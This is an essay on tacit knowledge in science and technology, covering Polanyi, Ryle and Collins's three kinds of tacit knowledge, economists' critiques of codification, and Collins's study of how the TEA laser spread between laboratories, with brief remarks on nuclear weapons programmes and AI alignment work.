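# Tacit knowledge in building scientific apparatus and weapons

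## What tacit knowledge is and how researchers detect it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down or cannot write down, though they can use it and pass it on to someone working beside them. Explicit knowledge has been put into words, symbols, drawings or files, so others can receive a copy without its author being present. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Sociologists and historians of science have since used the idea to study how laboratories, workshops and weapons programmes learn from one another, and why they sometimes fail to.

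If every expert in a technology left and only the documents remained, what capable newcomers could build, and how quickly, would depend on how much of the experts' knowledge was tacit. The newcomers would need little more than time to read if all of it was explicit, but they would have to rediscover some of it if a good part was tacit. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that explicit knowledge stored by many people will last, barring a social catastrophe, whereas skills decay without practice and can die out when nobody takes them over. People who then want the skill back cannot simply copy it, because no sufficient set of instructions exists.

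The same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI). A language model is a program that predicts text and can, on that basis, converse, write and program. Its developers produce it by training, an automatic process that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does better on examples or on graded attempts. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, which its practitioners pursue in the hope of understanding and aligning advanced AI. People who work on alignment ask how much of their know-how anyone has written down because the answer bears on who else could do the work. A new laboratory or a government evaluator can read papers at once, but would have to get anything tacit from the people who have it. The answer also bears on whether the know-how would survive a change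 in the kind of system, and on how much of it theory could carry. (Tacit knowledge has a separate and older place in AI as an obstacle to programming, since nobody can code rules that nobody can state; economists call this Polanyi's paradox.)

### What people know and cannot tell

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses cycling and swimming as simple examples. A cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she does it. Polanyi explained this with two kinds of awareness. He called the cyclist's attention to the ride as a whole focal knowing. She also relies on many small movements that she is aware of only through the ride they add up to, and he called this subsidiary knowing. People have trouble putting the subsidiary part into words. A person also cannot be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A player who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses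 the stroke, and anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to lips and tongue will find that it gradually loses its meaning.

Polanyi believed tacit knowledge extended beyond bodily skill. He thought a textbook's list of disease symptoms was useless to medical students until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. He also described how the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, and recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking about.

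Polanyi argued that teachers can pass on such skills, which they cannot fully describe, only because pupils make an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. A pupil who fills the gap in the instructions has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell. Researchers can use motion studies to identify some of the movements afterwards, which helps in training, but a learner who has mastered each movement still has to find the knack of combining them.

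*Tacit Knowledge*, a London School of Economics paper, distinguishes a weak reading of the idea, on which people can work by rules without being able to state them, from a strong one, on which nobody could ever state them, and finds that Polanyi moves between the two. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described skill as the observance of rules "not known as such to the person following them", which leaves open that someone else could discover the rules. In the same book he wrote of technical processes that people can rarely specify completely, even after extensive research. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in a 1968 paper that the LSE paper discusses, argued that nobody can know how to do a thing unless the question of how one does it has an answer, whether or not the performer can give it. That is hard to deny, but historians can still use the idea of tacit knowledge, because an answer that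 nobody has yet worked out doesn't help newcomers who have only the documents.

### Why rules run out

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) argued on logical grounds that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case, and that no amount of the second kind of knowledge amounts to the first. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, may not see that it applies, or may not be able to work out what it requires in that position.

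Behind the example stands a regress argument, which runs as follows.

1. Suppose that people act skilfully only by first considering a rule and then carrying it out.
2. A rule does not apply itself. Someone has to see that it fits the situation and what it demands there, and can do this well or stupidly.
3. If all skill comes from considering rules, then applying the rule well requires a further rule about how to apply it.
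4. The further rule needs applying too, so it calls for another, and there is no last one.
5. On this supposition nobody could ever begin to act skilfully. People plainly do, so at some point they apply a rule without consulting another.

*Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives an everyday example. Someone following instructions that involve a screwdriver must already know what screws and screwdrivers are and how to use them, and a second sheet explaining this would itself take skill to follow.

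Ryle took the logical form of the puzzle from Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, because he has not yet granted (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. By the end of the dialogue, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and says several million remain. For Ryle, the mistake is to treat a rule of inference as another statement to learn. Knowing the rule means being able to move from the premises to the conclusion, and a pupil who cannot do this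 gains nothing from more premises.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found the same thing in school algebra. A pupil who can solve an equation knows that *x* means the same in chalk, in ballpoint or spoken aloud, on any day of the week, but that a capital *X* may mean something different. The *x* in *x* = 5*y* is the same as the *x* in 5*y* = *x*, but not the same as the *x* in *x* = 5*z* unless *y* equals *z*, although the pupil uses the letter in the same way in all three. Anyone who tries to write all this out ends up with something like a catalogue of every use of *x* so far, which gives no guidance for the next one. Collins added that we can sensibly say Mr Jones taught someone to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not that he taught them to use symbols that week.

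Philosophers still argue over the regress, and Small, in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, describes the current debate as one between intellectualism and anti-intellectualism. One intellectualist reply is that a skilled person knows the rules implicitly and doesn't need to stop and consider them. Ryle had already dismissed this reply as an evasion, since someone could have all that supposed knowledge and still perform like a fool. Even if the intellectualists are right, people who have only the documents are no better off, because implicit knowledge isn't written in them.

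The regress also proves little about any particular technology, because it applies to every written instruction, including those that work well. Ryle himself allowed that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he thought written rules useful to people who are still learning. All documents rely on skills their readers already have, so researchers have to check whether a particular group of readers lacks the skills that a particular set of documents requires.

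### Two ways of inferring it

Researchers have to infer tacit knowledge, because nobody can observe it directly and, almost by definition, people struggle to describe it. They look for experts who rely on judgment they cannot reduce to rules, and for technologies that people fail to copy from documents but can copy after contact with someone who has the skill.

The clearest evidence of unstated judgment comes from psychology experiments. Polanyi cited one by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Because the experimenters knew which syllables preceded the shock, they could show both that the subjects had learned them and that they could not report what they had learned.

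Field studies seldom have an independent way to check whether an expert's judgment is right. *'Tacit knowledge'*, Gourlay's review of how empirical researchers apply the term, includes two examples. A nurse felt that something was wrong with a patient after an operation, but the doctor saw no cause for alarm in the vital signs, and the patient later died of complications. The operator of a lime kiln said that the kiln did not sound right but could not, or would not, explain what he heard. The nurse's feeling can be compared with the outcome, though one death cannot show how often such feelings are wrong. Gourlay notes that nobody reported whether anything was wrong with the kiln. Experts also have some reason to think well of their own judgments when outsiders cannot check them, and according to the LSE paper, connoisseurship quickly becomes delusion and charlatanry.

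Expertise that seems tacit may also have once been explicit. Experienced doctors often reach a diagnosis without visible reasoning, but they learned the underlying biology from teachers and books, and can go back to it when the quick answer fails. Gourlay would reserve the term "tacit knowledge" for cases where researchers can clearly infer that people acted on knowledge they were unaware of. MacKenzie's definition is wider, covering knowledge that nobody has formulated completely, whether or not somebody could. The wider definition suits the study of apparatus better, since what matters there is what the documents leave out. But it groups together rather different things: know-how that people could write down but don't, physical skill gained through practice, and a community's shared sense of what counts as good enough.

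A failed attempt to copy an apparatus is firmer evidence, because the apparatus either works or it does not. Collins chose to study a new type of laser partly for that reason, and none of the builders he spoke to had made one from written sources alone. He visited the laboratories because he distrusted questionnaires and citation counts. He argued that those methods track what people state to each other, and that people report even that unreliably. One theoretical physicist had told an earlier researcher that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea.

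Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a task needs no tacit knowledge because a team succeeded with documents alone. The team may have brought the missing skill from a related trade, a possibility MacKenzie concedes for nuclear weapons, where civilian nuclear power and other military work can supply some of it. Or the team may have reinvented the device, learning little from the documents except that it could be built.

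### What else could explain a failed copy

Secrecy is the obvious rival explanation when know-how fails to spread. It can be subtle. Collins met scientists who answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing, so the visitor left without learning what he had not known to ask about. Withheld know-how is tacit in the wide sense, but only until its owner publishes it. To show that some knowledge is hard to pass on even willingly, a researcher needs cases where the source was trying to help.

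A lack of explicit facts can look much like a lack of tacit knowledge. The written account may omit a dimension, a setting or a supplier's name that could be supplied in one sentence. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the copy starts to work once the builders receive the fact by letter or telephone, without a visit or supervised practice. The check is harder to apply when the people at the source do not know which of their own settings matter, because they will not know which ones to send.

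Two laboratories can also follow the same procedure with equal competence and get different results because one has worse supplies or tools. Giving both the same supplies and tools would show whether that explains the difference, but historians can rarely arrange this.

When a project is abandoned, lack of money or motivation is probably the easiest alternative to missing tacit knowledge to overlook, because the record looks much the same whether the builders could not finish or no longer wanted to. Dennis begins *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* with a list of what a state needs to acquire nuclear weapons. The list, which he calls incomplete, includes materials, several kinds of specialist, computing power, money, sites for building and testing, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project, as well as the will to do it. A programme that lacked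 any of these could stall even if its staff had every relevant skill.

Success after contact is ambiguous for the same reasons. A visitor from a working laboratory may bring a spare part, an unpublished number and some encouragement along with the skill, and any of these could explain the success. In the most convincing case, a well-funded team would receive full documents and the right materials from a willing source, try hard and fail, then succeed after working beside someone who had done it before. Real histories rarely meet all these conditions. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the wartime record, interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the spread of the bomb to other countries, but called their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

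## Three kinds of tacit knowledge and the dispute over writing it down

Builders who fail to copy a device from documents cannot tell from the failure alone whether anyone could have written down the missing knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it stays unwritten. Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of how people happen to deal with one another, somatic tacit knowledge because of how human bodies and brains work, and collective tacit knowledge because a community holds it and people acquire it by taking part. He called them weak, medium and strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit.

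Most skills contain all three kinds. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins replied to two reviewers of the book. One had given a master craftsman's skill as an example of the relational kind, and Collins objected that a craftsman's work also depends on shared standards. He admitted that his own earlier writings had failed to distinguish the kinds. The kinds are easy to confuse because they feel the same to a learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge.

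### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins describes relational knowledge as "tacit for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for business readers, adds that the knowledge may take too long to set out, or that the people who have it may be poor teachers. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry describes a doctor who is running late and, while examining a patient's rash, doesn't notice that she is annoyed about the wait. He would have known if he had paid more attention or if she had said so. People can write down any such detail once they have noticed it and want to share it, and a machine can then store or follow it like any other instruction. Collins adds that they can do this only a bit at a time, and an author can't list in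 advance everything a reader might not know.

Collins finds relational knowledge the least theoretically interesting of the three kinds, but Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrated on it because secrets show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. Relational knowledge also matters a good deal for weapons and commercial equipment, whose owners deliberately withhold details.

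The standard example of somatic knowledge is balancing a bicycle, and Polanyi worked out a rule for it. If the bicycle tilts by an angle α while moving at speed v, the rider must steer towards the tilt along a curve whose radius r satisfies

r ∝ v²/α.

At a steady speed, a rider who tips twice as far has to turn on a curve of half the radius. At twice the speed, the same tilt requires a curve of four times the radius. Nobody can ride by working this out, because the bicycle would fall over before they finished. Collins suggested that a robot with faster reactions might manage it, and the *Call for Papers* for a journal issue on his book noted that bicycle-riding robots already existed. Collins concluded that the obstacle lies in human bodies, not in the task. He makes the same point about typing. People slow down when they attend to the keys, but a machine that scanned print and retyped it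 would not.

Somatic knowledge can therefore be written down and built into a machine, but a person who reads the formula still has to practise. Instruments may also detect patterns that the body cannot sense. Henry imagines a rash that comes and goes with small changes in skin temperature and antibody levels. The patient could never describe the pattern, but an instrument that measured both might reveal it.

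Riding in traffic takes a different kind of knowledge. A cyclist at a busy junction has to make eye contact with drivers in a way that gets her across safely without provoking them, and the right way differs between Amsterdam, London and Delhi. Collins reports that people in China rode at night without lights, in ways that Western cyclists would have thought suicidal. No handbook covers these conventions, because they vary with place and company and keep changing. He found the same in baking, where machines can take over much of a master baker's work but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Builders of apparatus make that sort of judgment whenever they decide that a part is good enough.

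Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and that machines lack it because they do not share human social life. He allows that some genius may yet find a scientific explanation of social life. Commoncog accepts the category but disagrees that machines could never have such knowledge. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, so machines can evidently acquire many local conventions without anyone writing them all out. Language models, which learn from what whole communities have written, further challenge Collins's view. What he had in mind is closer to the narrower question of whether a driverless car would adjust to a foreign city as readily as a visiting driver does.

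People can say some things about collective knowledge. Henry and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during ordinary appointments, then interviewed them about the recordings. One patient said she was satisfied because her doctor was much kinder than her last one. She could make that judgment and state it, though nobody could give a general formula for what counts as kindness in a doctor. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had merely failed to notice at the time. We probably can't infer much about medicine as a whole from that proportion, since interviews can only bring out what people can put into words.

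### The finer list of 2001

Nine years before the book, Collins (2001) drew up a longer list in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, while studying why physicists outside Russia could not repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals. He asked what an experimenter might pick up by visiting the laboratory of another who had already succeeded.

- Concealed knowledge is what A keeps back, or what a journal has no room to print. It is relational in the later division.
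- Mismatched salience arises because a new experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and A and B attend to different ones. A does not realise that B needs telling, and B does not know what to ask. Collins later classed this as relational too.
- Ostensive knowledge is what A can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting B feel something, but not by words, diagrams or photographs. The 2010 book puts it under relational knowledge, although it comes close to somatic knowledge when B must also train a hand or an eye.
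- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit of A's that matters without A knowing it. B copies the habit, and neither notices that anything important has passed between them. This is relational as well, since later research may identify the habit and let A describe it.
- Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge is what people do without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. The later division splits this item, with bodily skills going to the somatic kind and language to the collective.

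Four of the five items are relational, which suggests that A could have put much of what a laboratory visit supplies into a letter, if A had known what to include. Collins also described how such difficulties fade. A and B may find out what the other was missing, scientists may come to understand the experiment better, or the skill may spread until most people in the field have it, still without a written account. Manufacturers may also package the experiment as ready-to-use equipment.

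### What counts as making it explicit

Collins counts four things as making knowledge explicit: giving a fuller account of it (elaboration), converting the account into a more usable form (transformation), building a machine that does the task (mechanisation), and explaining the task scientifically. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that by these criteria a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit when an engineer programs a robot to ride a bicycle, even if the cyclist has never heard of the robot. He thinks Collins describes the task of cycling but overlooks anyone's knowledge of how to do it.

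Collins says he studies knowledge as a kind of stuff that people pass around and has little interest in how it feels to have it. He concedes that this is hard to reconcile with his view that only humans know anything. As a practical remedy, Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, proposes specifying for whom, when and in which of the four senses a piece of knowledge is explicit. Balancing a bicycle is explicit for the engineer, who has a scientific explanation and a machine, and tacit for the child on her first ride. Knowledge may likewise be tacit for newcomers who have only the documents, even when those documents contain the engineer's formula.

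### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle in 2001 that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. In their example, Hannah cannot ride a bicycle, and Susan points to John, who is riding one, and tells Hannah that this is a way for her to ride. They say that knowing how to ride is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way to do it.

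Hannah may believe Susan and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson answer that she has the fact in the wrong form. To know how to ride, she must grasp that way of riding under what they call a practical mode of presentation, roughly as someone ready to do it. A manual would give her the fact but not this way of grasping it.

The philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton, in a 2013 book, defended tacit knowledge on different grounds. They saw a dilemma in the idea. If nobody can say what a skilled person knows, it is unclear why it should count as knowledge, but if somebody can say it, it no longer seems tacit. They therefore denied that people can put all knowledge into general terms that make sense anywhere, but also denied that some knowledge cannot be expressed at all. On their account, people can articulate everything they know, but sometimes only by demonstrating it on the spot.

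*Tacit knowledge second stab* (Thornton 2020) illustrates this with a béchamel sauce. One cook follows a recipe with fixed weights and times. Another cooks the butter and flour until they look right, then adds milk a little at a time, watching the sauce thin and stiffen again, more slowly each time. She has to stop before adding so much milk that the sauce would never thicken. She can express what she knows by showing someone the pan and saying "that degree of stiffness", provided the onlooker can see what she means.

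Thornton and Collins also disagree about rules. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add two but, after reaching 1000, writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and believes he is going on in the same way. Collins took this to show that a stated rule never fully determines its correct use, and that a community's tacit knowledge fills the gap. Thornton, following the philosopher John McDowell, replies that there is no gap for people brought up in the practice, who can simply see which way a signpost points. Esther Meek (2013), reviewing Gascoigne and Thornton's book from Polanyi's side, complains that they try to make tacit knowledge respectable by the standards of explicit knowledge, although Polanyi held that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowing.

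Gascoigne and Thornton count a demonstration as telling, but it needs the cook, the pan and a prepared onlooker. Their account is in effect a generous reading of what Collins called ostensive knowledge in 2001.

The dilemma is more serious for habits that nobody understands. Early builders of one kind of laser copied a short electrical lead from working models without knowing that its length mattered, and Thornton doubts that anyone knew anything about the lead, tacitly or otherwise. Collins would dismiss the puzzle because he equates knowing with knowing how to do things, and he can fairly say that the copies worked. But builders who do not know why a lead is short have no reason to keep it short when they change the design, so whether a habit involves any understanding matters in practice.

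### Whether a community can know anything

The sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner denies that collective tacit knowledge exists. Turner (2013) argues in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that Collins confuses the collective with the social. In Turner's view, the evidence shows that people learn from and adjust to one another, which is social, but not that a group possesses a single body of knowledge beyond what its members have. He has long asked how the same unspoken content could get into many heads when nobody can state it. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), he said that people do not have "cookie cutter brains" that have all downloaded the same program. He holds that they form their own habits, which stay roughly in line because everyone deals with the same public objects, rituals and corrections.

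Turner told a story about a Chinese head of department who went silent during their conversations. Turner assumed he had been unclear and repeated his point more forcefully, which produced more silence. He eventually learned from a travel guide that silence meant the man did not like what he was hearing. For Turner, a practice is something people discover by comparison, when their expectations fail. The story also shows that someone outside a community can sometimes state one of its conventions in a sentence.

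Gulick (1998), in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, called Turner's alternative "needlessly atomistic" because it explains everything through individual habits. Collins compares the social to Newton's gravity, which nobody could see or touch but which had obvious effects. Newton could calculate those effects, however, and Collins offers nothing similar for the social, which limits the comparison's usefulness.

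Toyota's case fits either view. Commoncog reports that competitors could not reproduce the company's production system after its architect, Taiichi Ohno, published a book about it in 1988, or after they hired experts away from Toyota, but new employees at Toyota picked it up quickly. Collins could say that the knowledge belonged to the company, while Turner could say that the experts' habits worked only alongside the colleagues, equipment and routines they had left behind. Both would expect a rival who recruits one or two specialists to be disappointed. On Turner's view, though, a rival who could move enough of the people and their equipment would acquire all of the knowledge.

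### What it costs to write things down

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) objected, in their "skeptical economist's guide to 'tacit knowledge'", that much of what is called tacit is knowledge that people could write down but have not found worth the expense. Suppose writing a manual costs F, training a newcomer in person costs p, and training one with the manual costs m, which is less than p. The manual pays for itself once the number of newcomers exceeds F/(p − m). If a manual takes 200 days to write and saves ten days per person, more than twenty people have to use it. Only a handful of laboratories may ever want a new instrument, so its builders can reasonably go on teaching visitors in person.

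Cowan and his co-authors also described groups whose members learned from a "codebook" but no longer consult it because they have absorbed it. A visitor who sees no document concludes that their knowledge is tacit. The sexing of day-old chicks, a favourite example of inexpressible skill, partly fits this description. Thornton points out that many experts learned from diagrams they later outgrew, although some accounts imply that they cannot say how they do it. A Japanese poultry farmer named Kojima acquired the skill after reading about the theory, by practising on chicks that were sixty days old, then thirty, then progressively younger.

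Learners still needed practice despite the diagrams. It took them four to six weeks of instruction to sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy, and years to reach 98 per cent at more than 1,000 an hour. The first complaint in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall, 2002) was that Cowan and his co-authors had not separated knowledge about the world from skill, as a discussion of codification has to. Johnson and colleagues also argued that knowledge loses some of its character when people codify it, that most useful knowledge is a mixture of tacit and codified, and that codification is not always progress. A manual may, for instance, lock in a procedure that its users would otherwise have kept improving.

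Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, gives a reason to expect such losses. He argues that a person who makes tacit knowledge explicit composes new statements for a particular audience, guided by a sense of what that audience will understand, rather than reading out sentences already in the head. If so, F is not a one-time cost, because a manual for today's technicians may be of little use to readers with a different training. Paul Nightingale, in a 2003 critique of the economists, drew on the philosopher John Searle's idea of the Background, the abilities a person must already have before a sentence can mean anything to her. A longer manual would run into Ryle's regress again, because readers would need such abilities to understand the added sentences too.

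The economists' point still holds for relational knowledge, where what people write down often depends on money and motive. It is much weaker for somatic and collective knowledge, because the saving p − m may be small however much anyone spends on writing.

### How each kind travels and disappears

Relational knowledge needs dividing further here, since an owner can disclose a secret at will but cannot disclose a detail that nobody has noticed.

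| Kind | Why it is unwritten | What would transmit it | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational: withheld | The owner gains from secrecy | Disclosure, or a visit to an owner who is willing to talk | The owners die or disperse without telling anyone |
| Relational: unnoticed | The holder does not know that it matters, or what the reader lacks | Working side by side, or research that identifies the detail | Someone changes a habit, part or supplier without knowing that it mattered |
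| Relational: too costly to write | Too few people would use the document | Teaching in person, or money and time for writing | The people who remember leave before anyone records it |
| Somatic | People cannot act on the rule fast enough, or cannot sense what they are doing | Practice, usually with demonstration and correction; a machine can sometimes replace the skill | Practitioners stop practising and train nobody |
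| Collective | The judgments shift with circumstances, and nobody can state a general rule for them | Taking part in the community for long enough | The community breaks up or stops taking in newcomers |

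## The laser that could not be built from published papers

Collins had never heard of tacit knowledge when he did the study that made him known as an expert on it. In 1971 he was a master's student at the University of Essex who needed a dissertation topic when he came across some physicists trying to build a new kind of laser. In an interview, Fetz and Collins's *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018), he recalls that he meant to trace how the technique spread, much as American researchers had traced the spread of information among doctors. But he had been reading philosophy influenced by Wittgenstein, and he expected to find people learning something like a language, not collecting separate facts. A referee for the resulting article, *The TEA Set* (1974), remarked that its subject was really tacit knowledge, and Collins added the term long after he had written the rest.

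### A small laser that either fired or did not

Physicists drive a gas laser by passing an electric discharge through the gas. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of spreading evenly. Early in 1970, when nobody else had got much past half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Its builders used pulses too short for an arc to develop. They also sent the current across the laser's axis instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The design became known as the "transversely excited atmospheric", or TEA, laser. Collins disguised the laboratories he studied and called this one Origin.

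The laser suited Collins because money and organisation could explain little of any failure to build it. Several would fit in one room. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory would already own. Someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A later version, the double-discharge laser, might take several weeks because some parts were hard to machine. Builders also knew when they had succeeded. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. The test was less reliable for the largest models. One physicist told him that laboratories avoided demonstrating their big lasers, which worked unpredictably, perhaps one day in five.

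Collins looked for builders in the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the laser and some months before anyone could buy one. He used snowball sampling, asking at each laboratory for the names of others, and found seven in Britain: a defence laboratory that he called Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, usually while they showed him round, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

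Snowball sampling could have missed a group that had built the laser from the papers without talking to anyone, because other builders would be unlikely to name it. One such group would have refuted Collins's main finding. He therefore sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications to the Science Research Council, which funded research, and searched for articles that cited the original papers. The three checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already knew about. That is reassuring, though each check missed at least three of the seven laboratories he knew about. If the checks were independent, and each was as likely to find an isolated laboratory as one of the seven, all three would have missed it about one time in five (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.21).

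### Twelve links

Most British physicists first learned from a note in *New Scientist* in January 1970 that the laser worked. A journal had turned down Origin's first article after a referee found it not particularly interesting. The first formal article came out that June and gave more detail, but not enough to build the laser. About thirteen papers a quarter then cited it. Even so, nobody Collins had spoken to by 1974 had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

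Every laboratory in the study except Origin had learned from one that already had a working laser. Collins's diagram of the main transfers has twelve links. Four of these involved people going to work at the source laboratory for some time as visiting fellows, students or temporary staff. The others relied on visits and telephone calls.

Most of the links between laboratories followed older relationships. Six came after earlier exchanges about other equipment, and five more involved people who knew each other directly or indirectly. In one of those five, a physicist at the laboratory seeking help had been best man for someone in another department of the laboratory that could provide it. Only one link began with just a letter, and it looked fragile until the laboratory that sent the letter began to place students at the other.

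Within Britain the diagram looked like a star with Grimbledon at its centre. The other six laboratories hardly helped one another, and eight of the fifteen pairs among them had not heard of each other's work on the laser. Collins put the lack of cooperation down to competition. Small university groups feared that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster, while Grimbledon was far enough ahead to have little to lose. Ignorance was not the main reason, since nobody made contact after Collins mentioned the other names in his interviews. When he later deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, it did not follow this up either.

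Teaching everyone became a burden, though. Grimbledon became harder to reach as enquiries mounted. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that his development work had stopped for a full year because so many people wanted him at conferences and lectures. He reckoned he had travelled 86,000 miles.

Only people who had built the laser could teach others to build it. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that builders passed on more than a list of facts, which a well-informed go-between could have repeated. Someone who has built a working laser can also look at a learner's failed copy and suggest what to try next.

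### Inductance and a banister rail

Scientists who visited a working laser often still could not build one. They went home, built a laser that did not work, and then telephoned or went back. Collins thought such failures were inevitable because the people they learned from did not fully understand their own device. One builder said he had four conflicting theories of how the double-discharge laser worked. His group had found the design by accident when they added a row of wires to disturb the electric field and the discharge improved for unrelated reasons.

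One overlooked detail was inductance, the tendency of a circuit to resist sudden changes in current. A physicist at Origin told Collins about a laser that another laboratory had built successfully. He could see from earlier experience that its success depended on the transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought quite insignificant. The builders had evidently got the inductance right without knowing that it mattered.

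Collins has since used a different part of the circuit to explain the point. According to Physics Today, the trouble lay in the lead between a large capacitor, which stored the charge for each pulse, and the laser's top electrode. A longer lead has more inductance, and more inductance slows the pulse. In a simple circuit with inductance L and capacitance C, the time the current takes to rise is proportional to

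√(LC),

so four times the inductance means a pulse that rises half as fast. The laser depends on getting the pulse over before an arc can form, and a slow pulse ruins it. A circuit diagram shows that the capacitor and the electrode are connected but not how far apart they are. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. Anyone who had been to a laboratory with a working laser would instead build an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, whether or not they knew why.

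By contrast, builders took more care over the electrodes than they needed to. The source laboratory for one double-discharge design supplied equations for the electrodes' curved shapes, known as Rogowski profiles, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory had made rough shapes with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

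The equations were explicit and could have gone to anyone by post. But the learners lacked a sense of how closely they had to follow the equations, and contact with the source had made this worse by giving them a false idea of the tolerances. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by working together.

### From one laser to experiments in general

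Collins returned to the subject in 1975 in an article with R. G. Harrison on building a TEA laser, subtitled "The Caprices of Communication". His book *Changing Order* (1985) examined how scientists repeat each other's work, using the laser and two more contentious cases, the detection of gravitational waves and experiments on the paranormal.

The book states the finding more strongly than the 1974 article did. In a passage quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Collins argues from the failure of written sources that everyone who copied the laser had obtained "a crucial component of the requisite knowledge" through personal contact and discussion. This conclusion is plausible but does not strictly follow. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with a successful builder, but some might have managed without that contact, given more time. The book also includes in its general argument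 the failures of builders who relied on go-betweens, which the article had covered in little more than a footnote.

*Changing Order* also describes a scientist who had one working TEA laser and wanted to build a second. He had explicit instructions and his own experience, and nobody was withholding information from him, yet the job was still surprisingly hard. Secrecy and a lack of contact with skilled people do not easily explain this difficulty, which suggests that a builder's know-how may be partly tied to the particular machine he got working. Still, he had a great advantage over a newcomer because he knew that such a laser could work and roughly what a working one was like, so he had good reason to keep looking for the fault.

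Collins could tell which lasers worked because a working one made the wall smoke, but gravitational wave detectors gave no such clear sign. In 1972 he drove some 7,000 miles around North America visiting laboratories. As he crossed Nevada, he realised that he could not compare the successful builders of wave detectors with the unsuccessful ones, because the physicists themselves disagreed about which detectors worked. Fetz and Collins report that he thought for about twenty minutes that he had wasted his grant, then saw that the physicists' problem was more interesting than his own. To know whether a detector worked, the physicists needed to know whether there were waves for it to detect, and to find that out they needed a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. His method of comparing builders therefore applies only where people can agree on what counts as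 success, and a comparable test of methods for aligning AI might not meet that condition.

Attempts to repeat an experiment can also reveal unstated know-how. *Replication after Collins* (2025), based on observing psychologists repeat earlier experiments, describes how the work forces them to consider what counts as the same experiment and the same result, and how much depends on skill, judgment and feeling. The laser builders had little need for such discussions because, even when they disagreed about electrodes, they could switch the laser on and see whether it worked.

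### Secrecy, facts and skill

We can learn little about the limits of writing from the failure to build the laser from the early papers, because the scientists who published them deliberately left things out. They wrote mainly to establish that they had built it first. A member of Origin told Collins that what goes into an article is "always enough to show that you've done it, but never enough" for anyone else to do it. Some builders thought the early articles would have misled them more than helped them.

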